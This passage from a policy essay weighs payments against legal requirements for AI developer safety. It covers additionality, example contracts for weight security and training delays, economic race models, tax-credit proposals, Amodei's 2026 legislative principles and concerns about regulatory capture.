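The unneeded payments also did some good. Jayachandran (2022), in *The Inherent Trade-Off Between the Environmental and Anti-Poverty Goals*, found that owners who would have earned little from selling trees reported higher incomes in villages with the programme, while other owners reported no clear difference.

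A low additional share is therefore a reason to compare costs and benefits, not a reason to reject a programme automatically. If companies keep their promises, a payment is worthwhile when:

additional share > payment ÷ public value of one real change

If a payment is $25m and the change is worth $125m, the government needs more than 20% of recipients to be additional. A third of them are in the first example. The Ugandan programme could afford some waste because $28 a hectare was small compared with the climate damage from clearing the land. The value of a change is much harder to estimate for AI, so a government might use the formula in reverse to calculate how much harm a commitment would have to prevent to justify its price.

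Payments might also weaken people's own reasons for acting well. In *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior*, Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues report long-term evidence that this did not happen in Uganda. It is uncertain whether company boards would react as Ugandan forest owners did.

### Two contracts with an AI developer

The same tools produce very different contracts for a security upgrade and a training delay. All figures in this table are assumptions.

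| Term | Security upgrade | Training delay |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Protect the weights of every leading model with listed measures that the developer lacks | Start a named training run 90 days late and start no similar run elsewhere |
| Cost to the developer | $100m, minus $40m in benefits to itself | $2bn in lost business |
| Baseline | Plans and budgets approved before the government announced the reward, plus an inspection at signing | A checker's finding that chips, power, data and code are ready, plus the developer's earlier schedule |
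| Evidence | Attempts to steal the weights, by testers the government chooses | Computing records, compared with power use and cloud invoices |
| Payment | $70m: $14m on installation, $28m after a first test and $28m after a surprise test two years later | $2.1bn, held in escrow until six months after the delay |
| Penalty | Repay everything, plus 25% | Lose the payment and a $500m deposit |

The security contract pays $70m, slightly more than the $60m the developer would lose by doing the work. If there is a 30% chance that the developer would have upgraded anyway, the expected cost of each upgrade caused by the payment is $100m ($70m ÷ 0.7). The developer's earlier plans make it harder to pretend that it had not intended to upgrade, though it could have left the upgrade out of them if it expected a reward.

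A developer that skipped the work would save $60m and risk losing $87.5m, including the penalty. To deter this, the testers would need at least a 69% chance of catching it. That seems achievable for measures they can inspect directly, but less so for a subtle weakness that only a foreign intelligence service would find. Without the test after two years, a developer could remove an inconvenient safeguard as soon as the payment arrived.

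The delay contract has a weaker baseline. Confirming that a run is ready to start rules out a shortage of chips or data, but even without the payment, the developer might have waited to improve security, as Anthropic did in November 2026. The developer's earlier schedule would help show when it planned to start, but companies often miss their schedules. With a $500m deposit, the checker would need at least a 77% chance of detecting a secret run. If that chance were 50%, the deposit would have to be $1.9bn.

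Even a delay that is genuine and additional might achieve little. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only about 5–7% of that time. At that rate, a 90-day delay would postpone them by roughly five or six days, at a cost of about $330m–470m for each day of postponement. The government could also limit the developer's experiments during the delay, which would probably postpone those capabilities further but raise the price. It could make the contract take effect only if the main rivals signed similar ones, but any one of those rivals could then hold out for more money.

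### How large would the reward have to be?

A company's size matters less for a research credit than for a delay. Suppose a developer earns $40bn a year and can hire another safety researcher for $400,000. A 25% credit saves it $100,000 on that researcher, whatever its total revenue. The head of a safety team can use the saving to argue for a larger budget, and it may determine whether the team gets another ten people. A credit that costs the government $10m could therefore change what the developer studies, even though $10m is about two hours of its revenue.

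Delaying a launch involves much more money. If a new model would bring in $6bn in its first year, losing a month of sales would cost about $500m, so a $10m credit would cover about 14 hours of delay. The loss would be smaller if customers waited, and larger if they moved to a rival and stayed. Either way, a credit designed for research budgets is very unlikely to keep a finished model off the market.

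Permits, electricity and government contracts could be worth enough to affect a company's decision to launch a model, because they can limit how much it sells for years. But a reward that large would attract every developer, including those that had already planned to wait. It would also be harder for the government to withdraw, since taking power or contracts away from a company that broke its promise could disrupt the hospitals, businesses and public agencies that use its models.

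## When is paying for safety better than requiring it?

Paying makes most sense when officials cannot yet say exactly what a company should do, or cannot legally compel it. Once they can describe a measure and check compliance, requiring it is usually cheaper. In models of competition between AI companies, rewarding a safe result can work well, but simply lowering a company's costs can make a disaster more likely.

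### Can a subsidy make a race more dangerous?

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled a race in which each company buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance makes a company more likely to win, but nobody collects the prize if there is a disaster. Two formulas describe what the computing power achieves:

performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β

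safety = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a company does not cause a disaster, so a safety of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. A and B measure how productive the company is, α and β measure how strongly each kind of work responds to more computing power, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

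If the companies are identical and computing power becomes cheaper for all of them, a disaster becomes more likely when:

θ × β > α

In other words, the extra performance reduces safety by more than the extra safety work increases it. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, θ is 1.5, and a company with a 10% chance of causing a disaster doubles its spending on both safety and performance. That chance rises to 11.7%. If θ is only 0.5, it falls from 10% to 8.5%.

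Nobody knows which case describes today's AI, because researchers have studied how computing power improves performance far more than how it improves safety. But several rewards that governments might offer, such as cheap electricity and fast permits for data centres, lower the cost of computing power whatever companies use it for. A government that offered them in return for a modest safety promise could make the race more dangerous.

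When θ is not too low, a small subsidy for only one of two equal competitors makes a disaster more likely. A very large subsidy makes a disaster almost impossible, because the rival can no longer compete and the favoured company can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the company only wants to win. If it also wants powerful AI as soon as possible, it may keep racing even without a serious rival. A government might also have good reasons not to give one company an unbeatable lead.

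Subsidising the more careful company can also backfire. If a company is careful because it fears a disaster more than its rival does, subsidising the rival is often better, because the careful company will not cut many corners to keep up, whereas the rival would. The result can be different if the companies disagree about how hard safety is to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one company thinks safety is trivially easy, it is better to subsidise the other company.

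Much therefore depends on what a company does when it falls behind. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, an earlier post on the same model, contrasts that model with an older one. In the older model, only the leading company can cause a disaster, and a company with no hope of winning drops out. In the newer model, such a company takes more risks instead. The leading AI companies are so close together that a modest subsidy for one seems unlikely to make the others give up.

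### Paying for a certified result

*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen's summary of later work with Trager and Emery-Xu, compares three alternatives to cheap computing power. The funder could subsidise only safety research, subsidise all spending by companies that reach a certified level of safety, or penalise companies that fall short of it. All three generally do better than a subsidy that companies can spend as they like. The subsidy for certified companies and the penalty can be much more effective than the subsidy for safety research, both in the safety they produce and in what they cost.

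One likely reason is that a discount on safety research lets the company decide how much safety to buy, while a threshold makes the money depend on reaching a set level of safety. A certified subsidy also requires the company to be safe enough after it receives the money. If the funder simply supported the most careful company, that company could qualify on its past record and then use the subsidy to race. The safety credits described earlier mostly resemble the discount, which is the weaker design, because they pay for research spending.

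Companies might even welcome penalties. Each may want everyone to slow down but fear being the only one to do so. If rivals that cheat are certain to be penalized, it is safer for a company to be careful, and a larger penalty can be more attractive because it deters cheating more. This is consistent with calls by AI companies' staff for coordinated pacing.

### Everyday failures

Tsoy also compares subsidies with audits and fines, again only for everyday failures. In the model, minimum safety levels and fines for accidents cost the treasury little but reduce companies' profits. A very strict rule could lead businesses not to use AI or drive the AI provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits but require funding.

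A subsidy also has to go to the right company. If the businesses that use a model do their own safety training, they do less of it when the provider makes the model safer. Paying the provider then leaves total safety unchanged until the provider does so much that the businesses stop altogether. The payment looks additional because the provider does more safety work, but that work displaces work by the businesses. Paying the businesses would raise total safety. If they already leave all the safety work to the provider, paying the provider raises it instead.

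A moderate requirement can improve safety and also raise the combined profits of the provider and its customers, because it makes the provider, which tends to invest too little, invest more. Tsoy also suggests that a regulator could recover part of a subsidy by taxing the companies that benefit.

### Rewards, penalties and pledges

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that rewards may be the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. In their model, two companies race over many rounds, and the one that ignores safety moves faster. A safe company can penalise an unsafe rival by slowing it down or reward a safe one by speeding it up, but doing either slows the company itself. Penalties usually reduced unsafe behaviour more than rewards did, but unlike rewards, they also discouraged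 risks that the companies would have been better off taking.

If ignoring safety makes a company 50% faster, both companies in the model do better by being safe when the chance of disaster is above 33%, but they tend to choose safety by themselves only when it is above 78%. Between those figures, someone has to intervene. Below 33%, penalties count as over-regulation in the model. That is a very high threshold, and it results from assuming that a disaster wipes out the gains of the company that took the risk and harms nobody else. If the public would suffer too, penalties are justified at a much lower chance of disaster.

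Companies that offered rewards were rare in the model, because a safe company does better by accepting rewards than by giving them. If that is also true of real companies, rewards would probably have to come from a government.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) added a pledge to the same race. The pledge takes effect only if both companies agree. If a company breaks the pledge, its rival or an outside body slows it down, but a company that refuses to sign faces no penalty. In the middle range of risk, the pledge produced more safety than penalties alone in most of the cases they tried. At lower risk, companies did not sign.

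Signing is worthwhile in this model because the typical signatory behaves safely only if its competitor signs too, so the reward for signing is the competitor's restraint rather than money. A government could imitate this with contracts that take effect only when all the main developers have signed. But a company that refuses the pledge in the model can be as unsafe as it likes, which is the problem when the risks are catastrophic.

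These results depend on what someone can observe:

| Model | What someone can observe | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | The funder knows how productive and careful each company is, but cannot control how it uses computing power | Included |
| *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* | An auditor can judge from spending plans whether a company will be safe enough | Included |
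| Tsoy | The regulator enforces its rules perfectly | Excluded |
| Han and colleagues on rewards and penalties | Each company sees whether its rival was safe in the previous round | Only as a loss to the company that took the risk |
| Han and colleagues on pledges | A rival or an outside body sees when a company breaks its pledge | Only as a loss to the company that took the risk |

Real auditors see much less than this. A spending plan, for instance, is poor evidence of how safe a model will be. The schemes that do best in theory, a certified subsidy and a penalty, also need the most information, since both fail if the auditor cannot tell a safe company from an unsafe one. Cheap computing power requires almost no checking, but it is the reward most likely to speed up the race.

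### The case for paying

One of Arbel's reasons for paying is political. Senators can support a tax credit without arguing for restrictions on American companies, and they can present it as an investment in American leadership. When Arbel wrote this in April 2026, there was little support in Washington for rules. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) still described "political intransigence" in response to the industry's warnings.

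The politics changed in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress (Parekh 2026, *AI*). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for strict rules among the new members, but any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. A tax credit needs the president's signature too. Paying may still be easier than requiring, but neither approach has produced a federal law so far.

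A better argument for paying is that a law has to say what companies must do, and researchers do not yet know how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Arbel compares this with cars before the three-point seat belt. Volvo made the belt standard in 1959, nine years before American law required seat belts in new cars. Rewards could help AI companies find a comparable safety measure, which legislators could then require. Courts could act even sooner by treating the measure as part of the reasonable care a company owes to people it might harm.

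Volvo developed its seat belt without a safety credit, so the example shows that safety practice can come before law, but not that a government has to pay for it. A government could also fund the research at universities or in its own laboratories. One clear advantage of paying the companies is that they have the most capable models and the staff who understand them.

Arbel's credit for buyers of certified AI could also affect foreign developers, but so could a requirement that applies to every product sold in the country, as car safety standards apply to imported cars. Neither would affect a foreign developer that sells nothing there. The case for rewards over requirements is stronger for small domestic developers, which might not be able to afford to comply with a full set of legal duties.

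Finally, Arbel says that rewards are compatible with every other policy and "foreclose nothing". Congress can legally pass a credit one year and a requirement the next, but whether it would depends partly on the companies that had been receiving the credit.

### The case against

The leading AI companies are among the richest in the world, and many people would object to paying them to be careful. AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* makes a similar objection to support for data centres. The institute, which criticises the power of large technology companies, wants the federal government to repeal its tax breaks for AI companies. It wants strict conditions on any support that remains, but says those conditions must not become an excuse for new funding.

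Arbel's example of the credit for rare-disease drugs counters the claim that rich companies cannot respond to a subsidy, but it doesn't address the objection to making the public pay. Funding the subsidies through a levy on the industry would do more to address that objection, because careless developers would help pay for the careful ones. Tsoy's suggestion of recovering subsidies through taxes works in much the same way.

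A government can also put conditions on benefits it already provides. The July 2025 budget law lets companies deduct the full cost of data centre equipment in the year they buy it. Suppose a company buys $10bn of chips that it would otherwise have deducted evenly over five years. At a 21% tax rate and a 5% interest rate, the immediate deduction is worth about $190m to the company. If the deduction required it to protect its models properly, a security upgrade with a net cost of $60m would be well worth doing, and the government would spend nothing extra.

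Several conditions that the AI Now Institute proposed for other purposes would also suit model safety. Companies would have to repay support automatically if they broke the rules, and officials would rely on independent data instead of companies' own statements. The limits would cover a parent company and all its subsidiaries and joint ventures, which would make it harder to move risky work elsewhere. The institute also warns against merely preferring companies that promise to behave well. CHIPS Act subsidies for American chip factories favoured companies that promised not to buy back their own shares, which the institute says was not enough.

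Another objection is that the state should not pay for what it can require by law. In the previous section's example of ten companies, the government had to spend $400m to change the behavior of four. An enforceable law would produce the same four changes for the cost of enforcement, and the four companies would bear their combined costs of $90m themselves.

Paying is better in that example if officials have misjudged the costs. Suppose the change is worth $125m to the public but the last company would lose $300m by making it. A law would force the company to make the change, at a net loss to society of $175m, whereas the company would decline an offer of $40m. Paying therefore limits the damage if a measure is badly designed, although a requirement saves money if the measure is well designed. Paying loses this advantage if the company that declines is the one most likely to cause a catastrophe.

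Payments can also give companies a reason to oppose safety requirements. A developer paid $50m a year for tests that no law requires would lose the money if a law required them. It could rationally spend millions lobbying against that law, even if it would run the tests anyway. Carbon credits gave governments a similar reason not to pass environmental laws.

An expiry date, such as the ten-year limit on the proposed safety credit, reduces this problem but still gives the company a reason to delay the law until that date. It would be better to guarantee the payments for a fixed period even if the measure becomes compulsory, because the company would then lose nothing when the law passed. The government would end up paying for some work that the law already required, but that may be better than years of delay.

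### What new laws might require

In November 2026 Amodei set out five principles for American legislation that go well beyond California's SB 53: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing of the most advanced models.

Under the proposal Parekh describes, developers would have to assess models they use only internally, as well as those they sell. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, would test the models and could block a training run as well as a release. The evaluators would work much like bank examiners, with the same access as employees. Amodei would leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that complied could still face lawsuits.

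Amodei prefers to pace advanced models by limiting capability rather than computing power. Under such a limit, a developer could not proceed with a model above a certain level of ability until it had adequate protections. The developer would have a reason to do safety research without being paid for it, because better protections would let it proceed sooner. The threshold resembles the certified level of safety in Jensen's later work, except that the reward is permission to continue.

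Amodei's proposed speed limit would make a company wait before using a new model to help build the next one. He recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes this as a sign of the pressure from investors and competitors. The gap is a good argument for a requirement, because a company may wait less time than it believes everyone should when its rivals don't have to wait at all. A law would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of waiting longer.

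Additionality matters less for a law than for a payment, because a government passing a law does not have to work out what each company would have done without it. A law that requires only what companies already do achieves nothing, but it wastes less public money than paying companies for the same thing.

Companies can comply with a law in name only, just as they can with a contract. A developer required to assess its models could always conclude that the risk is acceptable. It could get around a waiting period by calling a new model an update to the old one, unless the law specified how large a change makes a model new. A requirement also needs competent assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that most of the institutions needed for OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework did not exist yet. The FRONTIER Act would help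 create them, but Congress has not passed it.

### Would the companies write their own rules?

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Capture means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often in ways that hurt smaller competitors. An audit that costs $5m a year takes 0.01% of revenue at a company that earns $50bn, but 5% at one that earns $100m.

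Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks argued that this would eventually include much of Silicon Valley, though he thought some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to the leading companies. This is a sensible objection to a fixed threshold, because computing gets cheaper every year. Congress could address it by basing the threshold on a company's spending or revenue instead, or by raising the computing threshold over time.

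Some supporters of regulation share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues in the left-leaning New Republic that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. Amodei's plan includes some terms that a company seeking protection would be unlikely to choose, such as stricter state laws, continued exposure to lawsuits and a government veto over training. But a large company can bear heavy obligations more easily than a small one, so these terms do not settle whether the plan would protect large companies.

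Companies can capture rewards too, perhaps more easily than requirements. The companies that would claim a safety credit know the most about safety research, so officials would probably ask them to help define what qualifies. A generous definition would directly increase the money they receive. It would also attract less opposition than a strict law, because no company would have to do anything.

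### Requiring a minimum and paying for more

A government could combine the two methods by requiring measures that are well understood and paying only for work beyond them. The legal minimum would then be part of the baseline, and a company could not inflate that part by exaggerating its plans.

The legal minimum has to be high enough that the government doesn't pay careful companies for what they already do. Suppose a law requires a 14-day wait before a company uses a new model in its research, and the government pays $5m for each further day up to 60. A company that would have waited 30 days anyway now waits 60. It receives $230m for 30 additional days, or about $7.7m for each. If the law required 30 days, the company would receive $150m for the same change, or $5m a day. Raising the minimum would save $80m and force companies that are less careful to wait longer.

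No single minimum will fit every company. With a 30-day minimum, a company that would have waited 45 days anyway would still be paid for the extra 15, but a 45-day minimum might be too expensive for others. The government could waste less money by paying only for measures that hardly any company already takes.

Protection against state hackers is a good candidate for payment. According to RAND, nobody can yet provide it in full, so developers couldn't comply with a law that required full protection today. A government could instead require the security measures that are already standard and pay developers to build and test stronger ones. Once one developer had shown that a measure worked at a reasonable cost, the government could require it of every developer.

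Developers would anticipate this, and if success led quickly to a new legal duty, they might prefer to report that the measure was impractical. To avoid this, the government could promise several years of payments to the first developer to succeed and give the others a deadline for adopting the measure. The successful developer would then want the law to apply to its rivals, because they would bear a cost that the government had already helped it cover.
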